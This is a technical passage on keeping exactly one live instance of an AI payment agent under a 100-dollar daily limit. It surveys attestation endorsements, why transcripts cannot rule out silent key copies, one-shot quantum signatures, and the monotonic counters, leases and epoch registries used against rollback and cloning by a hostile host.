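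| Scheme | What it ties together | Whom the relying party trusts besides the chip maker | Platforms | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A report and a cloud company | The cloud company | SEV-SNP | None given |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | A machine's identifier and its owner | The owner | SGX, TDX | None given |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A report and a security chip in the provider's machine | The provider and the security chip | TDX in the prototype | 300 to 550 ms per TPM signature |
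| Google's host registry | A chip identifier and Google | Google | TDX | One web request |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A chip identifier and a physical location | A majority of the member organisations | Not tied to one vendor | None given |
| TEE Anchor | A chip identifier and an organisation | The organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA | About 5 ms |

A cloud company's machines can sign their reports with a key AMD calls VLEK instead of the chip's own key. AMD designed VLEK for cloud companies, so a bank with its own servers can't easily use it.

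Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner vouch for its machines. The owner collects an identifier from each machine and signs a certificate for it, and the relying party compares this identifier with the one in Intel's certificate. Intel includes the scheme in its attestation software. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) notes that the scheme doesn't check the hypervisor or other host software, so attacks from that software remain possible.

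Data Center Execution Assurance, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, includes those checks. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records hashes of the software a machine starts and signs them. A cloud provider can supply a virtual TPM for each virtual machine and certify its keys. An attacker might combine a report from a machine at home with TPM evidence from a data centre, so the design ties the two together:

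1. The confidential VM includes a hash of the TPM's signing key in its attestation report.
2. The virtual TPM and the TDX registers record the same stages of the VM's start, and the relying party checks that they agree.
3. On a machine where the customer controls the whole host, Intel's measured launch feature also covers the hypervisor, and the TPM's keys work only if the expected software started.
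4. Fresh nonces prevent replay, and time limits on simultaneous challenges help to reveal evidence that has come a long way.

Rezabek and colleagues implemented the design on Google Cloud servers with TDX. SEV-SNP lacks the registers for software loaded after launch, so they consider it unsuitable for now. The extra checks also add a component that can fail, and Sakurai cites an earlier attack that broke TPM attestation without physical access.

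Google's registry is much simpler. According to Flashbots, a company that develops software for Ethereum, a relying party can take the chip identifier from a TDX report's certificate and look it up with one web request to see whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots would prefer endorsements that any hosting company can issue, but Google's check was already available, so Flashbots added it to its verification software.

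The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared, signed register that its members can only add to. Before they add a machine, members establish its location, for instance by visiting it, and a majority must vote to add it. This suits participants who don't trust each other, but registration is slow and expensive.

With TEE Anchor, by contrast, a single organisation signs a certificate for the chip identifier of each of its own machines, and the relying party compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The organisation can revoke a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or discovers a theft, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

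Sakurai measured each operation at least 200 times. The check added 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, which was 36% of the time for ordinary verification. On SGX it added 5.5 milliseconds, which was only 4.5% because ordinary verification there included a call to a remote Microsoft service. Sakurai contrasts these figures with 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM's signature and 550 for a hardware TPM's. The comparison isn't quite fair to the TPM designs, because it sets checking a certificate on a fast processor against the slower task of producing a signature on a small security chip. TEE Anchor's figures also leave out the time to create and send the attestation report. A delay of half a second seldom matters for an agent that attests once per connection.

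### What an endorsement leaves out

All of these schemes rely on someone's records of where machines are. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest data centre operator who removes an endorsed server from the building. Its identifier stays the same, so the server keeps passing the check until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. Relying parties also need a safe way to get the lists. Participants in the IETF discussions asked how a relying party would learn which identifiers are legitimate, and Sakurai treats certificate distribution as out of scope.

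Having a cloud company vouch for its own machines is somewhat circular, because the enclave was meant to make trust in that company unnecessary. Rezabek and colleagues accept part of this circularity. They trust the company to guard its servers and issue correct certificates, assuming it would lose more than it gained by attacking its own customers, but they don't trust its software. This leaves the firm with less to take on trust, but it must again trust any employee who has access to the server and could tamper with the hardware.

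Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also mitigates diversion and relay attacks on TLS, on the assumption that any enclave with an approved measurement is as trustworthy as any other. Diversion then does harm only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack. The assumption is reasonable if the firm only wants to keep a document secret, but it fails for a spending limit, because two enclaves with measurement M each keep their own total. Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion to another data centre from diversion within one. Checking an endorsement of the organisation can detect diversion to another data centre, but if an attacker diverts the firm's connection from one of the organisation's servers to a clone on another, both servers pass the check.

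Suppose the bank accepts the payment agent only on servers endorsed by one cloud company. A forged report made with a key from somebody's home server fails, because the company hasn't endorsed that server's identifier. But if K comes from a key service, ten agents on ten endorsed servers can still receive it and spend 1,000 dollars a day between them. Accepting only one chip identifier doesn't prevent this, because the host can start all ten agents on that server, and their reports will all match the same endorsement.

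## What a proof of uniqueness would have to show

A firm that asks for proof that its agent is the only one may mean any of three things. Exclusive possession means that one instance holds the private half of K and nobody else has it. Single execution means that no second instance of the agent is running now. Single history means that no state of the agent has two successors, so if the agent has saved a total of 40 dollars, at most one next total can follow from it. Each can hold while the other two fail:

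| Case | Exclusive possession | Single execution | Single history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps K only in memory but seals its list of rejected invoices, and the host starts a second instance from that list | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Only one instance runs at a time, but an administrator kept a copy of K, and the host restarts the agent from an old file | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Two replicas hold K, but the bank accepts a payment only if it extends one shared log | Fails | Fails | Holds |

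In the shared-log case, the log has a single history even though the two replicas have separate conversations with the model. Anyone claiming a single history therefore has to specify which record has it.

Enforcing the 100-dollar limit requires a single history for the daily total and a K that stays inside approved code, but not single execution. Single execution matters more when two running agents would interfere with each other, for example by offering the same supplier two different prices. Exclusive possession matters most when the key also decrypts the firm's documents, because a second holder can then read them without sending anything.

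### The silent copy

Suppose the bank wants proof that no second copy of K exists. K is ordinary data, so a copy is exact and making it leaves the original unchanged. Compare two situations:

1. One agent holds K and answers the bank's questions.
2. The same agent holds K and answers the same questions, while a copy of K lies on a disk in somebody's drawer.

The agent runs the same code on the same inputs in both, so the bank receives the same messages. If T₁ and T₂ are the transcripts, meaning the full records of the two exchanges, they have the same probability distribution, and so

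Pr[the bank accepts T₁] = Pr[the bank accepts T₂]

A test that accepts a lone agent 99% of the time also accepts an agent with a silent copy 99% of the time. Adding more questions or stronger cryptography doesn't help, and neither does asking the agent whether it has been copied, since it has no way of knowing about a copy stored on a disk.

A transcript can show that a copy exists, for instance if the bank receives two orders and one honest agent would never have signed both. But the absence of such orders doesn't prove that there is no copy, because a copy could go unused for a year and then sign an order.

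A proof of uniqueness has to make at least one of the argument's three premises false. The premises are that somebody can copy what the agent holds, that the bank learns about copies only from its exchange with the agent, and that a copy can stay silent without affecting that exchange.

### At least one holder, never at most one

Cryptographers do have protocols that prove possession of a secret, called proofs of knowledge. In Schnorr's protocol, a standard example, the private key is a number x and the public key is g^x:

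1. The agent picks a random number r and sends a = g^r.
2. The bank sends a random challenge c.
3. The agent answers with s = r + c·x.
4. The bank checks that g^s = a·(g^x)^c.

To see why a correct answer is evidence of knowledge, imagine saving the agent's state after step 1. Give it the challenge c and note its answer s. Then restore the saved state and give it a different challenge c′, which produces s′. Both answers used the same r, so

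x = (s − s′) / (c − c′)

With x = 7 and r = 5, the challenges 3 and 8 give the answers 26 and 61, and (61 − 26) / (8 − 3) = 7. Anyone who can reliably answer the bank's challenges therefore holds enough information to compute x.

The bank can conclude that at least one party has the key, but not that only one has it, or even that the holder is the machine it is talking to. That machine may be forwarding the challenges to somebody else. The reasoning also depends on copying, because it restores the agent to its state after step 1, just as a host does when it restores one snapshot twice. The formula then recovers x much as the repeated random number recovered the ECDSA key.

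Amos, Georgiou and colleagues (2020), in *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication*, use the same rewinding to show that an ordinary computer can't sign a message of the bank's choosing with a key that works only once. Somebody could save the computer's state just before it received the message, let it sign, then restore the state and have it sign a different message with the same key.

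### Hardware that keeps the only copy

With trusted hardware, the premise that somebody can copy the key may be false. *Understanding Attestation* explains that if a TEE's attested code faithfully implements a protocol, the TEE uses the private key it generated only as that protocol allows. So if the protocol has no step that exports the key, nobody else obtains it.

The silent-copy argument still holds for the transcript by itself. But the bank now has a reason to think the situation with the disk in the drawer can't arise, and it can be only as confident of that as it is in the reason. For the payment agent, the code must generate K from good random numbers and neither seal it nor send it to a replica, the report must show that debugging and migration are off, and nobody may have put an interposer on the memory bus. If all this is true, the instance has exclusive possession of K. This doesn't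 guarantee single execution, because the host can start a second instance with its own key without changing the first instance's report.

### An instance identifier on an ideal processor

Would better hardware close the gap? Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, define an ideal version of the processors that manufacturers try to build, so that cryptographers can prove what such a processor makes possible. The machine's operator has two main commands:

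1. Install. The operator submits a program. The processor draws a random identifier, the eid, and creates an empty memory for it.
2. Resume. The operator names an eid and supplies an input. The processor runs the program on the input and the memory stored under that eid, and replaces the memory with the updated version. It then signs the eid, the program and the output.

The ideal processor has no command that reads out the memory or restores an earlier version of it. Each eid therefore has a single history, and a program that generates K on its first call and never outputs it also has exclusive possession of K. Even so, single execution fails, because the operator can install the payment agent a thousand times and get a thousand eids, all with genuine signatures. A bank that wants one agent has to pick one eid and refuse the others.

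Pass and colleagues use the model to build stateful obfuscation, in which a server runs a program it cannot read and the program keeps state between calls. In their example, a hospital outsources a sensitive database. Each statistical query uses up part of a privacy budget, and the program must stop answering once the budget is gone. A daily spending limit has the same structure. They prove that stateful obfuscation is possible with their ideal processor but not with perfect obfuscation alone. Hardware tokens that keep no state are not enough either.

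Real processors differ from the model in ways that matter for copying:

| | Ideal processor | Current hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier for each instance | In every signed output | In SEV-SNP reports, but not in TDX reports; SGX can't tell identical enclaves on one machine apart |
| Memory | Persists from call to call | Disappears when the instance stops |
| Ways to copy or restore an instance | None | Sealed files, saved images and, with faulty software, migration |
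| Signer | Some genuine processor, without showing which | Often a recognisable chip |

The mismatch in the memory row is the most serious. The model has no power cuts, so the enclave instance identified by an eid never needs to save its state to disk. A real agent that must survive a restart does need to save its state, and the host can give the same file to two instances. SEV-SNP's REPORT_ID is similar to the eid, but it changes when the agent restarts, so the bank can't use it to link the agent's states before and after the restart.

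Pass and colleagues say they don't claim that any existing processor provably matches their model. Barbosa, Portela and colleagues (2016) developed another model in *Foundations of Hardware-Based Attested Computation and Application to SGX*. They list defining a "party" correctly among the obstacles to proving protocols on such hardware secure. In ordinary protocols, a party is whoever holds a certain key, but that definition no longer determines how many parties there are once a host can run the same program fifty times.

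### Keys hidden in obfuscated code

*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests a different approach that needs no special hardware: hiding an agent's private key in obfuscated code. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its text no longer reveals how it works. The kind cryptographers have constructed is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). With iO, if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart.

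The post is about theft of the key from a compromised server. Obfuscation addresses this in principle, although the post describes current constructions as impractical for many applications because they need too much computing power and memory. Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't make the agent unique, because the host can copy the whole program, with K inside, and run it ten times without extracting K.

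Obfuscation doesn't enforce the spending limit either. An obfuscated program is a fixed string of bits, so it can't record what it has spent and has to get the day's total from the host. The program could sign each new total so that the host can't invent one, but the host can still give this morning's signed total to all ten copies. This is the cloning attack on sealed files, except that the copies don't have to run on one machine.

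The same post proposes having the server prove, with a short cryptographic proof called a SNARK, that the agent's approved code produced a transaction. A small device that holds the key would check the proof and sign. One reply proposes removing the key and having a blockchain contract check the proof directly. Without a key, exclusive possession is no longer an issue. But a proof that the code ran correctly doesn't show that it ran only once. Ten copies with ten invoices can produce ten correct proofs, so the device or the contract has to keep the total across copies.

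### Registries and Douceur's result

That solution drops the premise that the bank learns about copies only from its exchange with the agent. If all relying parties consult a common registry that lists one instance at a time, they can know that no second instance is registered. An unregistered clone may still run and read whatever its keys can decrypt, but none of those parties will act on its orders.

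Whoever runs the registry has to decide which applicants are distinct. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is hard in an open network. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many, for example to outvote everyone else. Douceur deliberately favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can block anyone else, and public-key cryptography works. But his model has no trusted authority to vouch for identities.

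Without one, a participant can only test newcomers itself or rely on others who have. To test a newcomer, it can demand something that takes resources. In one of Douceur's tests, the newcomer receives a random value y and has to find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z strung together ends in n zeros. This takes about 2^(n−1) attempts, while checking the answer takes one. Douceur proves four limits on such schemes:

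- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can pass them one after another with the same computer, and there is no limit.
- If participants accept anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, then q dishonest participants can vouch for any number of invented ones.
- If honest participants test at different times, even a weak attacker can gain extra identities. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, it can get 100.

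Such a system can therefore keep out false identities only if all participants have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, and more participants must vouch for a newcomer than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

Cloning is the reverse of a Sybil attack, with many instances behind one identity. Resource tests don't help against it because they show only that an agent has at least a certain amount of resources. An agent with a silent clone can solve a puzzle as easily as one without, since the clone isn't sent one. A storage test could do slightly more if the bank knew exactly how much memory a machine had. The agent would fill all of it with random data from the bank and return excerpts on demand, which would leave no room for a clone on that machine but wouldn't affect a clone on another. Douceur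 notes that a lasting storage test also leaves a participant little capacity for other work.

A trusted authority makes the Sybil problem manageable. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur gives no method for this. Chip makers do part of this when they certify processors. A bank that opens only one agent account per chip identifier can stop a single server from opening a thousand accounts, but not from running many agents behind one account.

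### Signing keys that work once

Quantum physics offers a way to prevent copying without trusting the machine's operator. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Measuring a qubit yields one of the two values and destroys the superposition. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state.

This isn't enough by itself, because an agent that creates its own key knows how it did so and might repeat the procedure. Amos and colleagues explain how a hash function H that maps many inputs to each output can prevent this:

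1. The agent prepares a superposition of all inputs to H.
2. It computes H on the superposition and measures only the output, a random value y. This is the public key.
3. What remains is a superposition of every input x with H(x) = y. This is the private key.

Repeating the procedure gives a different y. If the agent had two copies of the private key for the same y, it could measure both and would probably get two different inputs with the same hash. For a suitable H, finding such a pair is infeasible even with a quantum computer.

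To sign a single bit, the agent converts the private key into an input x that hashes to y and starts with the bit it wants to sign. Anyone can check the signature on an ordinary computer by calculating H(x). Signing both 0 and 1 would again require two inputs with the same hash. Ordinary hash functions probably don't let the agent control the first bit of the measured input, so H needs a special structure. The result is a one-shot signature, made with a key that even its creator can't use to sign two different messages.

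Amos and colleagues proposed such a function in 2020, but withdrew their security proof after an error in it came to light in 2023. Nobody had found an actual attack. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) gives a new construction with a proof.

An agent has to sign more than once, so each signature also covers the next public key. The agent uses key 0 to sign the first order together with the public half of key 1, then uses key 1 to sign the second order together with the public half of key 2, and so on. To fork this chain of signatures, someone would have to sign two different successors with the same key. The chain therefore has a single history, and the bank can verify this from the chain alone.

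Amos and colleagues also describe budget signatures, which fit the payment agent well. Suppose the firm authorises a key with a budget of 100 dollars, and the agent has invoices for 70 and 60 dollars.

1. The agent generates two new keys, one with a budget of 70 and one with a budget of 30.
2. It signs both public halves with the original key, which destroys that key's private half.
3. It signs the 70-dollar order with the 70-dollar key.
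4. The 60-dollar order now fails, because the only remaining key has a budget of 30.

Restoring an old file doesn't help the host, since the file can't contain the quantum key, and running ten copies of the program doesn't help either, since at most one of them has the key. A single bank could enforce the same limit by tracking the total itself. The chain is more useful if the firm has accounts at several banks that don't share records, since each bank can check that the budgets add up without asking the others.

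The agent can also move to another machine. The new machine generates a key, the old one signs the public half of that key, and only ordinary messages travel between them. A crash is harder to handle, because nobody can back up a quantum key. The firm has to authorise a new key, and it can't tell whether the old machine crashed or the host disconnected it. If the host disconnected it, two budgets are in use.

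Passwords don't benefit, because the agent has to send a password as ordinary data, which anyone who receives it can copy. Amos and colleagues explain that even a quantum memory that lets a fixed secret be read only once is impossible, because reading a value that was certain in advance need not disturb the state.

### Assumptions and missing machines

Shmueli and Zhandry's proof assumes that iO and one-way functions both exist and withstand attackers with a great deal of computing time. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The proof also assumes that Learning with Errors (LWE) is hard to solve. In LWE, the attacker must find secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Shmueli and Zhandry also give a construction that needs none of these assumptions, but it requires all parties to use an oracle, an idealised black box that evaluates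 certain functions without revealing anything else about them.

LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems. The attack concerns structured lattices, whose algebraic properties make cryptography more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). Shmueli and Zhandry assume plain LWE, which uses generic lattices without that structure. According to CIRG, a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen their theoretical foundations (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). CIRG also mentions recent attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty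 of a logic problem, but these also concern structured lattices.

So the November results do not refute the LWE assumption, but CIRG refers to mainstream systems, and Shmueli and Zhandry need a version of LWE whose errors are extremely small relative to the other numbers, which makes an attacker's task easier. The new attack could matter more at the start of the chain, where the firm authorises the first key with an ordinary signature. If the firm used ML-DSA, a US standard built on structured lattices, that signature would be the type the attack targets. The attack is still far from practical, because CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of the standard.

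Participants must also trust the setup. They need common public parameters, and Amos and colleagues note that when these contain an obfuscated program, whoever generates them may know a secret trapdoor and must destroy it.

The machines needed to run these schemes don't exist yet. Quantum states decay, and a signing key has to survive from one payment to the next, so Huang, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory*, tried to shrink the key. Its size depends on the security parameter λ, commonly 128. Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, calculate that Shmueli and Zhandry's original scheme needs on the order of λ⁴ qubits for long messages, and reduce this to λ². Some of the 2026 schemes need only on the order of λ. Ignoring constant factors, for λ = 128 the key shrinks from about 268 million qubits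 to 16,384 and then to 128.

*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) translates the scheme into explicit circuits for generating keys, signing and verifying. Quantum Computing Report describes the work, from the companies QPerfect and BTQ, as a blueprint for future fault-tolerant quantum coprocessors. The number of operations includes a term that grows with the cube of one of the scheme's size parameters. A more serious problem is that the circuits implement the scheme without obfuscation, although the guarantee that a key signs only once depends on hiding some of their parts. Hiding the quantum part of key generation requires an efficient way to obfuscate quantum circuits, which nobody has.

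### One line of signatures, many copies of the agent

Even if all of this existed and the payment agent had a one-shot key, its code, model and conversation would still be ordinary data. The host could run ten copies alongside the one quantum key, show them all a forged invoice, and let whichever copy accepted it use the key. The attack would be as likely to succeed as it would with ten ordinary clones. The chain would show one regular payment and the signatures would have a single history, even though ten copies of the agent had considered the invoice.

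Preventing this means tying the quantum key to the program's state as well as to its signatures. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work. An issuer compiles a program with memory into a protected form that comes with a quantum token. Running one step uses up the token and produces an output, the next state and a new token for that state. A user can't return to an earlier state or continue it in two directions, because the token for that state is gone. In one example, a company sells access to a powerful AI model. The customer would run the model locally for at most k steps, and the program would enforce the limit without a server keeping count. The token hardly grows as k increases.

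This weakens the claim that a program always remains copyable, but so far only in theory. Liu and colleagues prove security in the oracle model, with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a heuristic substitute for the oracle. They leave even a workable definition of security without an oracle to future work, since known impossibility results rule out some candidates. An agent would also need its language model inside the protected program. If the model ran outside, the host could submit the same invoice to it ten times and pass on only the answer the host wanted.

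## Keeping one live instance with counters, leases and ledgers

Nobody can yet build the quantum keys that would rule out copying, so a firm that wants a single live payment agent needs a record that the host can't reset. The smallest such record is a hardware monotonic counter.

### Counters against rollback and against clones

An enclave has to use a counter differently against each attack, as Wilde, Briongos and colleagues explain in *Forking Attacks on SGX Applications are Real*. To stop rollback, the enclave raises the counter whenever it seals its state and includes the new value in the sealed file. When it opens a file, it compares the value in it with the counter. If the payment agent's counter is at 12, a file from before the last payment contains 11, so the agent refuses it.

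Two clones that start from the current file both pass this check, and both can keep running if neither checks the counter again. To prevent this, each instance has to raise the counter when it starts and keep checking it afterwards.

Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Proof of Luck*, do this for a blockchain on which enclaves draw random numbers and the highest number wins the round:

1. When the enclave starts, it raises the counter and keeps the new value in memory.
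2. It draws its number and waits, for longer if the number is low.
3. It reads the counter again. If the value has changed, it stops without signing.

If A starts with the value 13 and B then raises the counter to 14, A reads 14 and stops, so only the newest instance keeps running. The host can shut A down this way, but it could also cut the power. A has to store the value that its own increase returned. The BI-SGX clones passed their counter check because each read the counter only after both had raised it.

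A gap remains between the last check and the signature. The host can let A read the counter, pause A, start B from a total of zero, and then let A sign its order for 100 dollars. B can spend another 100 dollars. To close this gap, the agent has to record each payment before it signs the order.

### Recording a payment before making it

The counter and the sealed file change separately, and the agent may crash in between. Niu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Narrator*, compare the two possible orders. If the agent raises the counter first and crashes before saving, the counter stands at 13 while the latest file contains 12, and no file will ever match again. If it saves first, it can recover from a crash, but clones can then produce several files with the same number:

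1. The counter stands at 12. A receives an invoice for 95 dollars and seals a total of 95 with the number 13.
2. B receives an invoice for 5 dollars and seals a total of 5, also with the number 13.
3. A raises the counter to 13 and pays the 95 dollars.
4. The host stops both instances and restarts the agent from B's file. The number matches, so the agent starts from a total of 5 and can pay another 95 dollars.

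The day's spending reaches 190 dollars, although the counter never went backwards. Niu and colleagues therefore store a hash of the state instead of a number. A's file and B's file have different hashes, so only one can match the stored hash.

The timing of the record also matters. *MammothDP* (2026) describes a system that trains models on private data inside an enclave and must stop when it has used up a privacy budget. An earlier system, ElephantDP, updated its trusted record after each computation. The host could request a computation, measure its timing to learn about the data, kill the enclave before it saved anything, and repeat this without limit. MammothDP updates the record before the computation starts, using a chain of hashes:

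new value = Hash(old value, input)

After a crash, the enclave can reprocess only the latest input. It fixes its random seed at the first start, so a repeated run gives the same result.

The payment agent has a similar problem with forged invoices. Suppose the model accepts a particular forgery 10% of the time, and the agent records a rejection only after the model answers. The host can kill the agent before it records each rejection and try again, needing ten attempts on average. If the agent records the invoice first and a repeated run gives the same answer, the host gains nothing by retrying. This requires a model whose answers are reproducible, which a model service outside the enclave may not guarantee.

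MammothDP's chain works with any store that can read and write a value, including a TPM. That isn't enough to stop clones, because copies A and B could both read the old value before either writes a new one. The store has to compare and write in a single step, replacing the value only if it still matches the one the copy read. If A's request arrives first, B's fails because the value has changed.

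With such a store, the payment agent works out its new total, asks the store to record the hash, and signs the order only after the store confirms. If the host pauses the agent at that point, the order goes out late, but the total already includes it.

### Hardware counters in practice

A separate Intel enclave once provided monotonic counters for SGX, but Intel says server hardware doesn't have that enclave. Intel also removed the counters from all Linux platforms with version 2.9 of its development kit, according to its *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*. The counters remained available on Windows 10 PCs, which doesn't help a firm that rents Linux servers. Intel notes that some cloud companies use a TPM for counters instead.

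These counters were slow anyway. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reached only 13 increases a second with SGX's counters, and Niu and colleagues cite 97 milliseconds for one increase on a TPM. They also cite figures of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes before the memory wears out. An agent that recorded one payment a second could reach the lower figure in three and a half days. At 100 payments a day, the same memory would last about eight years, so a TPM could be enough for the payment agent.

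Some TPMs also do not detect a rollback of their own memory. *Hello Again* (2026) tested this on nine computers whose TPM runs in the main processor's firmware. Seven detected the rollback, but two AMD desktops, whose memory chips lack a replay-protected counter, did not. The sample is too small to show how common the weakness is, but a firm that relies on a TPM should check whether it detects rollback.

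A program can update a slow counter less often by grouping writes into batches and updating the counter once per batch. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential VMs, lets the user choose the batch size. With one write per batch, the host can undo at most one write. Larger batches are faster but let the host undo more. If the payment agent used batches of ten payments, a rollback could erase up to ten payments from the total.

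Even a perfect local counter covers only one machine. If a key service gives the agent's credential to ten servers, each server has its own counter, and none of them shows what happens on the other nine.

### Registering an instance

A registry on the network can cover every machine on which the agent might run. For each credential, it records the current instance's public key, an epoch number that rises whenever the credential passes to a new instance, the end of the current lease, and a hash of the agent's latest state. A lease is permission to use something for a limited time. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) mentions limiting the number of enclaves that run at once as one use of leases.

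Suppose A has crashed in epoch 7 and the firm starts B on another server:

1. B generates an instance key and keeps it only in memory.
2. The registry sends a nonce. B requests an attestation report whose report data is a hash of the nonce, its public key and the name of the credential.
3. The registry checks that the measurement is M, that debugging and migration are off, and that the machine is on the firm's list.
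4. If A's lease is still running, the registry refuses. Otherwise, it replaces A's public key with B's and raises the epoch number to 8, in a single step, so that two applicants can't both succeed.
5. The registry sends B the hash of the latest state and a signed token. The token contains B's public key, the epoch number and an expiry time.
6. B loads the saved state that matches the hash. It signs each payment order with its instance key and attaches the token.
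7. The bank checks the signature and the token, and refuses the order unless it comes from the current epoch.
8. B renews its lease before it runs out. The epoch number stays the same.

This design no longer needs the permanent key K. A crash still destroys the instance key, but this does no lasting harm because the successor registers its own key. The saved state must be readable on another server, so the agent can encrypt it under a key from a key service. A clone could then read the day's total, but the bank would refuse its orders.

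The state hash is as important as the lease. It makes B continue from the total A last recorded, so the host can't reset the total by crashing the agent.

### Why the enclave's own clock is not enough

The agent's code could check the time and stop when its lease runs out, but the host has considerable influence over the clock. Trach and colleagues describe how an operating system can interrupt an SGX enclave and set the processor's time counter back, or run the enclave in a virtual machine whose time counter runs slowly. The operating system can also delay signed times from a TPM, which takes 50 to 600 milliseconds to supply one even without interference.

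An accurate clock wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose A's lease runs until 12:00:30:

1. At 12:00:29, A checks the time and finds that its lease is valid.
2. The host pauses A before it can send its payment order.
3. At 12:00:30, the lease ends, and the registry registers B.
4. At 12:03:00, the host lets A continue. The next instruction sends the order.

A can't notice the pause, because it has already done its check. Adding another check just before sending only moves the gap.

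T-LEASE closes this gap inside the enclave with two features of Intel processors. SGX leaves traces in the enclave's memory when the host interrupts it, so the program can tell when somebody might have changed the clock. TSX groups instructions into a transaction that the processor undoes if an interrupt occurs. T-LEASE checks the lease and sends the result in one transaction, so the host can't pause the program between the two steps. In most of the configurations that Trach and colleagues tested, the timer slowed programs by at most 5%.

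The host still carries the network packets, so it can accept A's order at 12:00:29 and deliver it to the bank at 12:03:00. The bank therefore has to check the lease or the epoch number when the order arrives, whatever clock the agent has.

Trach and colleagues also require the lease to last at least as long for the party that grants it as for the holder. The agent can start counting its 30 seconds when it sends the request, and the registry can start when it grants the lease. If their clocks run at the same speed, the agent then stops before the registry gives the credential to anyone else.

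### A 30-second lease with five-minute tokens

Suppose each renewal gives the agent a 30-second lease and a token that the bank accepts for five minutes. A renews at 12:00:00, so its lease runs until 12:00:30 and its token until 12:05:00. At 12:00:05, the host cuts A off from the registry but leaves it connected to the bank. The registry registers B at 12:00:30. How long A can keep acting depends on what the bank checks:

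| What the bank checks | When it stops accepting A's orders | Overlap with B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the token's expiry time | 12:05:00 | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| The highest epoch number it has seen | When B's first order arrives | Up to 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| The registry's current epoch number, which it looks up every 10 seconds | By 12:00:40 | Up to 10 seconds |
| The registry's current epoch number, for every order | 12:00:30 | None, except for an order already in progress |

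Remembering the highest epoch number takes the bank almost no effort, but the bank will still accept A until it receives a message from B. This protects only that bank, so a second bank that has not heard from B would still accept A.

The firm could instead make tokens expire with the lease. The overlap then disappears without an epoch check, as long as the bank's clock agrees with the registry's. But the agent needs a new token at least every 30 seconds, and even a short registry outage stops it.

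How much the agent can overspend during an overlap depends on where it keeps its total. Suppose A has spent 40 dollars when the registry replaces it, and B starts from the same total. If each then records its payments only in its own memory, each can pay another 60 dollars, for a day's total of 160. If the agent must record every payment with the registry before signing, A can't pay anything more, because the registry rejects changes from epoch 7. The limit then holds even if the bank accepts old tokens, but A could still use its token for things that don't change the total, such as reading the firm's account statements.

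### When the registry is unreachable

If the registry itself fails at 12:00:05, nobody can register a replacement and A can't renew its lease. Payments stop at once if the bank checks every order with the registry. If the bank falls back on the token instead, an agent that doesn't record each payment can keep making payments until 12:05:00.

The fallback is safe only if the registry has failed for everyone. An attacker might cut off only the bank's connection to it. The registry could then register B while the bank, unaware of epoch 8, goes on accepting A. Stopping is better for small invoices because a supplier can usually wait an hour. A firm whose agent controls a cooling system might prefer to risk having two agents running for a few minutes.

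Restoring the registry from a backup also needs care. If the epoch number in the backup is 5, the registry will issue the numbers 6, 7 and 8 a second time and give new instances an old total. Sometimes a firm wants to return to an earlier state, for example after a faulty update has damaged the agent's records. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a way to permit such rollbacks securely and leave a record that others can audit. In the payment agent's case, the firm should restore the damaged records but not the day's total or the epoch number.

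### Who guards the registry

The simplest choice is to have one trusted party keep the registry. If the agent deals with a single bank, that bank can keep it and check it with every order. The bank has to be honest and protect its database against rollback, but the firm already trusts it with the money. If the agent acts at several banks, they have to agree on someone else to keep the registry.

Enclaves on different machines can keep one another's counters, as they do in *ROTE*. According to its abstract, an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting all participating machines to their initial state. Matetic (2017) reported that *ROTE* added 1 to 2 milliseconds to each update on a fast network. Niu and colleagues later found that an attacker could exploit the procedure for restarting a failed member to carry out both rollback and forking attacks. Their own system, Narrator, uses a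 corrected version of that procedure. With five machines on a local network, it handled about 6,000 updates a second, each in 3 to 8 milliseconds.

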